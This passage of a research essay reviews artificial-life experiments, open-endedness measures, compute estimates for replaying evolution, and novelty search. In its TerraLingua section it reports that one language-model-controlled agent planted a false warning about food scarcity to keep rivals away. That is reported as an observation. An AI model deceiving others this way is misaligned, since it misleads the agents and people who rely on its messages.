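To distinguish between the two readings, researchers would have to train agents without human text, demonstrations or lessons. They could place two groups of learning agents in the same rich artificial world, with equal computing power. One group would receive a single reward, such as stored energy. The other would receive that reward plus several intrinsic ones, such as rewards for novelty, practising skills and staying near companions. The researchers would then test both groups on kinds of problem that neither had met.

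If the single-reward group became generally intelligent and did as well as the mixed group, that would show that high ability doesn't require a humanlike variety of motives. The researchers would still need to check whether the single-reward agents had developed motives of their own, which they could do by putting them in a place where exploring uses energy and never brings a reward. A pure optimiser would stop exploring as soon as it had learned this, while an agent that valued novelty for its own sake might continue. If only the mixed group succeeded, that would show that mixed motives help in that world, but not that they are necessary, because a different single reward or a longer run might have worked as well.

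A second stage could test the borrowing directly if agents in both groups learned to keep written records. Researchers could train new models to predict equal amounts of text from each group, then compare the models' abilities. If models trained on the single-reward agents' records were just as capable, then language models probably didn't depend on the varied motives of the people who wrote their training text. If only the other group's records produced capable models, the borrowed-variety reading would look right.

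An easier version would compare models trained on different kinds of human writing, such as technical manuals and private diaries. But these differ in the knowledge they contain as well as in the motives behind them, so the result would be hard to interpret. The full version needs agents that can invent writing without human help, and that ability is a large part of what the experiment is meant to explain. Both groups might also stop improving early, as AdA did. Researchers would then learn nothing about motives, because a world that runs out of new problems would hold back both kinds of agent.

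## Whether artificial worlds keep producing anything new

An artificial world has to start evolution, ideally without a hand-written replicator, and then keep it producing new things. Experiments on the first step are fairly encouraging, but the evidence on the second is much less so.

### Replicators from random bytes

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, got self-copying programs from random ones mainly in BFF, a tiny programming language with ten instructions. Four of these move one of two pointers along a row of bytes, two add or subtract one, two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and two make loops. A byte has 256 possible values, and the other 246 do nothing when the computer reaches them. The experiment goes like this:

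1. The computer fills a "soup" with 2¹⁷ programs (about 131,000), each consisting of 64 random bytes.
2. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end into one program of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined program until the program ends or hits a time limit. Instructions and data share the same row of bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs.
4. It splits the result back into two programs of 64 bytes and returns both to the soup.
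5. It changes a few bytes at random and starts the next round.

There is no fitness function, and the computer never adds or removes a program. At first the programs mostly scramble each other. But sometimes a program appears that writes a copy of itself over whatever partner follows it. If the number of copies doubled every round, they would fill the soup in 17 rounds.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected replicator takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. Replicators took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

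These replicators were probably not in the soup from the start. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When they added one hand-written replicator at the beginning, that rose to 22%, so 128 rounds is often long enough for an existing replicator to take over. Random mutation wasn't essential, because replicators also took over in about half the runs without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

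Similar results appeared in other programming languages. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, new replicators often displaced the dominant ones several times in a run. Early replicators copied themselves a little at a time, and later ones replaced them by using an instruction that copies a whole block of memory.

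The exception was SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump to a different place in the program. No replicator appeared even after billions of executions. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, and when the researchers added one by hand, it often took over quickly. But the shortest they could write was 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator, and no replicator appeared in that either.

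Length probably explains much of this, though Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't expect it to be the only factor. If a replicator needs four particular bytes in a row, about one random string in 4 billion has them at a given position. If it needs 25, about one in 10⁶⁰ does. There may be many possible replicators of each length, but there would have to be an enormous number of the longer ones to close the gap.

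### What interaction contributes

Measuring takeovers doesn't show how hard it was to find the first replicator, because a replicator may appear and die out before it spreads. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), whose team included some of the original researchers, separated a replicator's appearance from its spread in *BFF*. They had developed a direct test for replication. The test joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, then does the same with the resulting copy, five times in a row. It repeats this in nine trials, and a program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

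They then compared the soup with methods in which programs never meet:

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
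| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beats uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but the best tuned sampling needs about 50 times fewer programs than the soup. This is because only about ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a uniformly random program contains two or three instructions, while one that draws half its bytes from the instructions contains about 32. The value 64 also helps because it makes the two pointers more likely to start 64 places apart, at the same position in each program.

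Sampling a whole new program changes far more than one interaction does, which could make the comparison unfair, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of only 1 in 200 per step. With the best tuned distribution of byte values, this search found a replicator after 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. With all byte values equally likely, it took 950 million. So random search does well here only if somebody first chooses a suitable distribution, which takes some knowledge of the language.

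Another experiment tested whether replicators form in the soup when copied pieces combine into larger and larger ones. The researchers cancelled any interaction that combined pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, slightly later when the limit was strict, but they no longer took over.

These results don't overturn the main finding of 2024, that the first replicator can arise without anyone writing it, but they change the explanation. A replicator needs interaction to spread, because a program on its own has nothing to copy itself onto, though interaction isn't an especially good way to find a replicator. This will disappoint anyone who hoped that a soup of interacting programs would be inventive in general, because sampling is a practical way to find very short programs but hopeless for long ones.

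### Tierra and Avida

Most earlier work skipped the problem of how self-replication starts. The biologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that does nothing except copy itself. According to Ars Electronica, which exhibited Tierra, the program finds its own size and location, copies itself one instruction at a time to another part of memory, and repeats the process. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the 80 instructions perform no operation. They form twelve markers of four instructions each, which the program uses to find places in its own code, such as the start of its copying routine.

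According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" divides processor time among the programs, and a "reaper" makes room by removing the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors. Copying errors and other mutations make the programs vary.

The markers mattered a great deal because a program searching for one could find it in a neighbour. Short programs evolved that had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's. These parasites had less to copy, so they spread quickly while hosts were common. Hyperparasites then evolved that seized a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited the groups, though Ray had not programmed any of these strategies.

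Avida, which was inspired by Tierra, also starts from a hand-written ancestor. Each program allocates new memory, writes its code there and splits off the copy. The main difference from Tierra is that researchers can set computing tasks and give extra processor time to programs that complete them, so these programs can copy themselves faster than programs that only copy. Avida's programs have evolved to compute fairly complicated logic functions this way.

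Both systems are much less impressive later in a run. According to *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, most of Tierra's diversity appears in its earliest stage. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tried to measure whether the programs became more complex. For each program, he estimated how many instructions could not be changed without altering how it behaved towards other programs.

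Over a run of 6 billion instructions, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions. A 397-instruction program that appeared much later had a complexity of about 34, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour. Standish warned that the run was not especially long, and that a different definition of behaviour would give different figures.

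Complexity did increase in Avida when researchers supplied a series of tasks. But Standish thought both systems quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. Adding more tasks postpones this, though a person then has to decide what the programs should become good at.

### Measuring novelty

Whether a system has really stopped producing new things depends on what counts as new. The best-known attempt to settle this is a set of evolutionary activity statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed in 1998. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, describes three measures:

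- Diversity is the number of kinds present at a given time.
- Cumulative activity adds up each kind's population over its lifetime, then averages this over all kinds.
- New activity is the number of kinds whose activity has just passed a threshold, divided by diversity.

A kind of program can become common by luck, so researchers also run a "shadow" version of the world that is as similar as possible but has no selection. Suppose one kind averages 200 copies for 100 time steps, giving it an activity of 20,000. If the highest activity in the shadow world is only 3,000, selection probably kept this kind going.

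Bedau used the measures to sort evolving systems into classes. In the highest class, diversity grows without limit and successful new kinds keep appearing. Tierra did not qualify, but the fossil record since the rise of multicellular life did.

Even the result for fossils can be disputed, because the measures don't show why diversity grew. Standish pointed out that much of the growth since the Permian period could come from the break-up of a single supercontinent. The number of species on a landmass rises roughly with its area to the power 0.3. Six isolated continents, each with a sixth of the original area, would therefore support about 6 × (1/6)⁰·³ = 3.5 times as many species in total. That growth would stop once the continents had separated.

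The measures have other problems. Packard and colleagues note that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they specified in advance, while the most interesting new kind may be one that nobody thought to count. For example, a count of Tierra's programs would treat a cooperating group as several programs. A finite run also cannot show that growth has no limit.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends Bedau's approach as the best available, but admits that few researchers use it. It also points out that Bedau's measures don't distinguish novelty that builds on earlier innovations from novelty that doesn't. MODES, a toolbox that came after Bedau's approach, measures several features of an evolving system separately. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of the MODES measures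 make sense only in Avida.

Results for individual systems are open to debate, but the general record is much less so. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as reaching a plateau in complexity. Geb, a world of creatures with evolving neural networks and no fitness function, is a partial exception. Packard and colleagues cite evidence that its most complex creatures become more complex as the world and the permitted number of neurons increase together. But this growth is logarithmic, so each doubling of world size and neuron limit adds only the same small amount of complexity.

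### Checking two worlds against Taylor's list

Taylor, who thinks that Lewontin's conditions are not enough for open-ended evolution, argues that five things are necessary, and claims that together they are sufficient:

1. Individuals reproduce robustly, meaning that they survive long enough to reproduce at least once.
2. The medium allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions.
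3. Individuals can produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Small changes often lead from one workable individual to another.
5. Something keeps driving evolution onwards.

Tierra's programs reproduce well, but only because Ray protected their memory. A program can't write to another program's memory, except for the block it has reserved for its offspring. Ray needed this rule because programs in earlier systems destroyed each other too easily. Taylor notes that the rule also leaves the programs fairly isolated, which limits how they can interact and weakens the drive for further evolution.

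Tierra's programs can produce more complex offspring, since a mutation can add useful instructions. The early parasites and their rivals show that small changes could produce workable new programs, and that other programs could create some pressure to keep evolving. Tierra's weakest part is its medium. The virtual processor that interprets the instructions is fixed, and although a program can find new ways to compute, it can't evolve a new sense or a new way of acting on its world, as animals have done many times.

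BFF gives its programs no protection, so the next program a replicator meets may overwrite its code. A replicator reproduces robustly enough once copies are common, but a single copy is vulnerable. The complexity of offspring is also limited. Although there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible programs of 64 bytes, no program can be longer than that, and programs have nothing to interact with except each other.

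Small changes can lead from one BFF replicator to another. In one run that the researchers traced in detail, the first replicator appeared in round 2,355, and a new family later replaced it. Competition for space creates some selection pressure, and in soups where programs could meet only their neighbours, several kinds of replicator competed at once. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list as an open question whether this would keep producing more complex programs.

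The list is a useful guide to what is missing, but it would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how much diversity or drive is enough. Whenever a system stalls, one can say it must have lacked one or the other.

### Hash Chemistry

Some newer models are designed so that the space of possible creatures grows along with the creatures. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews and extends one family of these models, also called Hash Chemistry. In the latest version, each cell of a square grid is either empty or has one of many types (1,000 in the standard set-up). A patch of touching non-empty cells counts as one individual.

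In each contest, the computer picks two non-empty cells at random and finds the patches they belong to. It then scores both patches with a hash function, a rule that turns any input into a fixed but seemingly arbitrary number. The patch with the higher score copies itself over the loser, with a few cells dying or changing type. A hash function can score a patch of any size, so there may always be a larger patch with a better score.

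The model can start from an almost empty grid with ten random cells. But people supply the copying and scoring rules, so the replicators don't have to evolve the ability to copy themselves. The score is meaningless, though, so nobody is choosing what the replicators should become.

The model's results depended on the size of the grid. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, patches stayed at two or three cells on average, even after 20,000 steps. New patterns kept appearing throughout, but tiny patches alone could supply them for a very long time, because 1,000 types of cell allow 4 million possible patterns of two touching cells and billions of three.

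On wider grids, many runs suddenly changed as one patch grew to fill about 65% of the grid, with tens of thousands of cells, and monopolised reproduction. This had little to do with its score. The computer chooses contestants by picking cells, so a patch with 1,000 cells enters far more contests than a patch with two, and gets more chances to copy itself. On small grids, the edges cut off growing patches before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama removed this limit by joining opposite edges, a giant patch appeared in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

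The model can sustain novelty without growth or produce growth that ends in a monopoly. Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge that size is only a crude measure of complexity, and a giant patch may not do anything a small one can't.

They got more variety when they changed the contests. In some contests, the computer scored the two patches together, so that patches could beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Patterns were most varied when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all contests did, patches stayed small and simple because selection had no consistent advantage to build on. Restricting contests to nearby patches also helped, much as Barricelli's worlds kept changing for longer when different areas had different rules.

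### Language models in a shared world

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world that starts out much richer. Twenty agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, send messages, give or steal energy, and reproduce. A large language model controls each agent. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or reaches the age of 100 steps. Agents can also leave notes, called artifacts, which others can read, edit, carry or destroy. The notes outlast their writers, so knowledge can accumulate across generations.

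The agents started sharing food locations, proposing joint projects and writing guides to who should do what. Some claimed territory or tried to give orders, and others replied with manifestos for independence. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south and recorded that it hoped to keep rivals away.

In the main set-up, where food was scarce and agents had little instruction about what to aim for, populations lasted an average of 1,671 of a possible 3,000 steps. When the researchers told agents to be creative, the agents wrote many more notes but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations lasted only 108 steps. Plentiful food didn't guarantee survival, but the comparison is hard to interpret because agents in that version also had a longer memory of events.

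The researchers measured novelty with another language model, which afterwards compared each note with all the earlier ones. Most notes scored zero, and only about 0.2% in the main set-up scored above 4.2 out of 5. Tracing which notes had influenced which gave better evidence of accumulation. The longest chains of influence in the main set-up averaged 175 links. Chains stayed short when agents couldn't read existing notes, which shows that the notes were building on one another.

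But long chains of influence may contain little progress, and the judge's standards were odd. A note that said "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5, presumably because it came first. Another, which announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer energy when activated, scored 4. Notes in this world contain only text, so the hub couldn't have transferred anything. The agents were telling new stories about their world, and the judge couldn't check whether a note gave them a new ability.

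The head start also makes *TerraLingua* weak evidence that intelligence can arise by itself. Its agents could already read, plan and negotiate, because their language model had learned from human writing. They inherited personality traits with mutations, but the researchers took the list of traits from human psychology. A small written culture evolved, which gave later generations more notes to read, but they were no better at thinking because the language model never changed.

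### From copying to thinking

The artificial worlds that start with the least built in have not evolved far beyond copying. BFF can start from random bytes partly because its language makes copying easy, with instructions that copy a byte from one place to another. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such emergent replicators with the self-reproducing machines that John von Neumann designed, which contain the machinery that builds the copy. Nobody knows of a simple instruction that would make thinking similarly easy.

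By a rough comparison, artificial replicators contain far less information than an adult human has learned. The Forth replicator takes one byte, or 8 bits. Tierra's ancestor has a complexity of about 70 instructions of 5 bits each, or 350 bits. Hillis estimated that an adult human has learned about 10⁹ bits, roughly 3 million times the figure for Tierra's ancestor. Evolution wouldn't have to supply all of that, since a good learner could pick up most of it during its life. But it would have to produce the learner, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

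The larger difficulty is that copying doesn't lead towards learning unless the world makes learning useful. Replication and problem-solving emerged together in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), but the researchers set the problems. In the original BFF soup, code for solving problems wouldn't help a program copy itself, and it would use up some of its 64 bytes.

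## How much computing and how rich a world it would take

Artificial worlds may stall because they are too small or run too briefly. The whole BFF soup takes up about 8 million bytes, and Tierra's runs are very short compared with the history of animals. If scale is the problem, the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on when people will be able to match the amount of optimisation that natural selection did.

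### Counting the operations

Shulman and Bostrom start from nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They assume that the main cost of testing a creature is simulating its brain as it grows and learns, so they count neurons:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. This is generous, since most small insects have only a few thousand.
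2. Birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures might raise the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly matter, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
3. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations (pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) for each second of the neuron's life. Models that lump neurons together need 100 to 1,000 times fewer, so perhaps only one. The most detailed models need about 10¹⁰.
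4. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run 10⁹ times faster than life.

With the least demanding neuron model, the total is 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second, and with the most detailed it is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with their multipliers, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would allow each neuron one operation every 1,000 seconds, less than any model they mention requires. 10³¹ looks like a mistake, and 10³⁴ is the better figure.

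Even the estimate of 10³⁴ may be too low. A review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. That is about 10,000 operations per second for each neuron, although human neurons have many connections and insect neurons may need fewer operations.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. She called it the evolution anchor, which Epoch AI defines as all the computing performed over evolution since the first neurons. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation. She assumed the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain does about 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at once, they perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Animals have had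 neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a rate, so comparing them requires choosing a running time. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer doing 10³⁴ operations per second would do about 3 × 10⁴¹ in a year. Finishing Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations in a year would take about 3 × 10³³ operations per second, and finishing them in ten years would take a tenth of that rate.

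The corrected lower end is therefore only about three times Cotra's figure. The upper end is 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, ten billion times the lower end, and nearly all of that difference depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

### How far away that is

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post, estimates that training Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 10²⁴ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives about 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and reports that the computing available for the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating either figure to 2026 at that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest runs.

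Cotra's total is 5 × 10¹⁴ times larger. With 3.6-fold growth each year, reaching it would take about 26 years, and reaching 3 × 10⁵¹ about 45.

Growth is unlikely to stay that fast, because much of it comes from spending more money and running computers for longer. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, it would take about a century to reach Cotra's total. Astral Codex Ten also gives a faster rate, 10.7-fold a year, but that includes better algorithms for training language models, which would not reduce the number of neurons in a replay of evolution.

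Energy is a harder limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it gets about 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations take 2 × 10²⁷ joules. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, put Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, so the replay would use all of it for 500 years. According to the blog Cold Takes, amounts of computing like the evolution anchor would become affordable this century if AI models kept growing and becoming more efficient at Cotra's rates. For a literal replay, that forecast looks far too optimistic unless computers become much more efficient than brains.

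### Adding the rest of the world

Both estimates count only the computation in brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so the computer has to simulate the surroundings too. Training AlphaGo, for example, involves keeping track of the board as well as the network.

Simulating the environment could add very little computation. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, and Ahuja and Schmidt give about 4 × 10¹³ for a computer that simulates the atmosphere. Running the atmosphere simulation for 10¹⁶ seconds would add about 4 × 10²⁹ operations, a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

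But a weather model contains no animals, and a Minecraft world is built for a few players. Giving the world as much computing as the brains, 10²⁵ operations per second, would only double the total. That is enough to run Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, but it is only 10,000 operations per second for each of 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations. So Sempere's objection matters little if the computing needed depends on the area of the world, but a great deal if it depends on how many creatures there are and how finely each one senses things.

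Ahuja and Schmidt also summarise a review by Jennifer Lin, who thinks replaying evolution would require bodies that connect brains to the world, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. She thinks simulating the world could take a large share of the computing, but doesn't expect it to be a technological obstacle. The range of designs may be harder to provide, because nobody knows how to specify it. Brains have complicated feedback loops and change their wiring during life, and Lin doubts that the neural networks of 2020 allowed for such features.

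*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and argues against counting only neurons. Learning improves a brain through the brain's own activity, but evolution improves a species' DNA, and a heart or a gut affects which DNA survives just as a brain does. The post therefore counts atoms, multiplying 10²⁸ per person by 10¹⁰ people and then by 10⁶ to include other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ operations. The post says 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.

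Simulating an atom for one second takes far more than one operation, but simulating every atom is probably unnecessary. A heart, for example, affects selection by keeping an animal alive, and a program can represent that with a few numbers.

Ege Erdil took a different approach and asked how much computing the Earth's energy could pay for. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which is lower at lower temperatures. As Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation, a year of the Earth's energy would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures at 3 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Erdil then makes four reductions:

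- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin;
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one operation takes many erasures;
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems use far more energy than the limit;
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy doesn't go into evolution.

That leaves about 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt consider this a more reliable upper limit on the computing that life did, but they point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The figure may therefore leave out much of the computing needed to simulate the world.

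They also replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, both below Cotra's total. But Erdil's reductions already imply roughly the efficiency of a brain, so the drop must come mostly from other assumptions. 10⁴⁵ seems a safer upper limit.

All these totals assume one run is enough. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil worries that evolution may have failed on a huge number of other planets. In Hanson's model, perhaps one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Repeating Cotra's run 10²⁰ times would take 10⁶¹ operations.

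One longer run would take much less computing than many repeated runs. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success rises with the *n*th power of the time available, where *n* is the number of hard steps. To have about 10²⁰ times the chance, a run must be 10⁵ times as long if there are four steps, but only 100 times as long if there are ten. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably at most a factor of a million. The saving depends on a world that keeps evolving for all the extra time, which artificial worlds have been bad at.

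### What steering saves

Other corrections reduce the estimate of how much computing is needed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection was an inefficient way of producing intelligence. Some of the selection went into races between immune systems and parasites, reliably lethal mutations kept arising, and the process made no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. An engineer could avoid much of this waste and also steer the process towards intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

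The table applies these savings to the two totals for brains alone and shows how many years it would take to reach each result from 2 × 10²⁶ operations at 3.6-fold growth.

| Saving | Starting from 10⁴¹ | Years | Starting from 3 × 10⁵¹ | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ | 26 | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 45 |
| 5 orders | 10³⁶ | 17 | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 36 |
| 10 orders | 10³¹ | 8 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 27 |
| 25 orders | 10¹⁶ | 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | less than 1 |

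With the largest reduction in computing, a graphics card that does 10¹² operations per second would finish the less demanding replay in under three hours. If so, people have had enough computing for years and lack only the knowledge of how to use it. The estimates therefore can't show that evolving intelligence would take too much computing, or that people nearly have enough.

Much of the reduction in computing would come from making intelligence matter more to reproduction. Suppose a cleverer variant starts as one individual in a million and leaves 0.1% more offspring than the others. It needs about 14,000 generations to become half the population. If the experimenter lets it leave twice as many offspring as the others, it needs only about 20. That is about 700 times fewer generations, but only because a person has decided that cleverness should affect reproduction more than it did in the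 original world.

Some ways of saving computation don't require selecting for intelligence. Avoiding mutations that are always lethal does not favour clever programs over stupid ones. Starting with working neurons removes the need to simulate the long history of molecular evolution, and is still compatible with grade 2 because nobody is selecting for intelligence. Removing parasites is more problematic, because in Hoffman's account creatures that exploit each other's weaknesses drive the evolution of intelligence. A narrower range of brain designs would also reduce the computation needed, but the engineer would have to know which designs to keep.

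Steering moves the process to grade 3, so someone who wants intelligence to arise at grade 2 can use faster computers and simulations that need less computation, but can't use steering to reduce the computation.

### How detailed the world has to be

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely, and they favour a fairly abstract one. AI programs already learn in settings such as symbolic mathematics and simple games, which take little computing to run. Testing competence may also take far fewer operations than simulating a creature's brain throughout its life.

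Using robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but the robots would have to live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years, even if engineers could build robots that survived and reproduced in the wild.

The drawback of an abstract world is that somebody has to choose its problems. If programs reproduce by proving theorems, the experimenter has selected for proving theorems, and the programs that survive may be no better at anything else, much as AlphaZero was good only at board games. A richer world could contain problems that nobody chose, which is closer to what the claim about spontaneous intelligence requires.

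In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield argues that artificial evolution will need a rich world, with whole ecosystems of species evolving together, because organisms create niches for each other. He cites work by Auerbach and Bongard in which more complex environments led to more complex bodies. Evolving their creatures took 100 years of processor time, even though the creatures only had to cross a ridged icy landscape.

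Winfield also tried to estimate the energy it took to evolve humans. For a lower limit, he counted only our direct ancestors, from single cells to hominids, and left out the plants and insects they depended on. He multiplied the energy an individual used before reproducing by the number of generations and the size of the population. His total is about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), but multiplying his figures correctly gives a tenth of that. For hominids, 46.5 million kilojoules × 400,000 generations × 1,000 individuals is about 19 exajoules, but his table lists 186. The other rows have the same error, so the lower limit should be about 800 exajoules, or a year and a half of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

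For an upper limit, Winfield took all the energy that living things have ever captured from sunlight, about 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules. This is seven billion times the corrected lower limit. Most of the difference depends on how much other life humans needed to evolve, which he thinks nobody can find out.

His argument is good evidence that other species matter, but it doesn't follow that a simulation must include all of them in detail. A program can represent grass as a quantity that grows back after something eats it. But nobody knows which simplifications would remove the pressures that led to intelligence.

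Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, and made little progress. They also noticed that success would have defeated the purpose of the evolution anchor, which is persuasive because evolution on Earth did produce intelligence. An estimate for a smaller world would rest on speculation about what might have been enough.

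## Whether search gets further with variety than with a fixed goal

A search that always builds on the highest-scoring solutions can reach a dead end and stay there, however much more computing it gets. A search that keeps many kinds of solution, including some that score badly, may get further. If so, selecting programs by their scores on intelligence tests would be a poor way to evolve intelligent ones. Steering evolution in this way makes the amount of computing feasible, but it could also make the search fail.

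### How a good score can lead nowhere

Suppose the exit of a maze is 10 metres north of the start. One corridor runs north for 9 metres and stops at a wall. Another runs 6 metres south before it bends round towards the exit. An experimenter breeds robots to escape, and gives the highest scores to those that finish closest to the exit. A robot that drives into the dead end finishes 1 metre away. A robot that takes the right corridor but stops at the bend finishes 16 metres away, so selection removes it. Small changes to the leading robots don't help, because a robot that backs out of the dead end scores worse than one that stays, so the population fills up with robots that stop in the dead end.

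*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. The score doesn't reward stepping stones, the intermediate forms that lead to a later success without resembling it. The paper's everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you have to push them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

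Deception occurs in reinforcement learning as well as in evolution. Jiang and colleagues point out that agents train on their own experience, so a mediocre habit can reinforce itself and keep an agent from finding a better one. This can happen even when rewards are frequent.

The usual remedy is a series of tests, each a little harder than the last. Lehman and Stanley object that writing the tests requires knowing the stepping stones. These are easy to identify for a maze, but nobody knows them for human-level intelligence, and the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to guess what should come first.

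### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, drops the goal altogether:

1. Each robot runs for a fixed time, and the computer records its behaviour. In the maze, this is just the place where the robot finishes.
2. The computer compares this behaviour with those of the other robots in the population, and with an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour was new when they appeared.
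3. The robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are those behaviours.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the robot goes into the archive.
5. The robots with the highest novelty reproduce, with mutations. The computer checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to know when to stop.

In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between the places where two robots finish. With *k* = 3, a robot in the crowded dead end might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 metres from its three nearest neighbours, which gives it a novelty of (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3 = 0.03. If a robot alone in the south corridor is 3, 4 and 5 metres from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is (9 + 16 + 25)/3, or about 17. The lone robot reproduces, even though it is much further from the exit than the robot in the dead end.

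Lehman and Stanley tested this in two simulated mazes by comparing novelty search with random selection and with selection for robots that finished near the exit. They ran each method 40 times, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors to detect the distance to walls and four to detect the direction of the exit.

| What selection favoured | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
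|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Finishing near the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

A later passage of the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for the hard maze, but this doesn't affect the argument. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while selection by distance needed 56,000. In the hard maze, selection by distance worked no better than picking parents at random.

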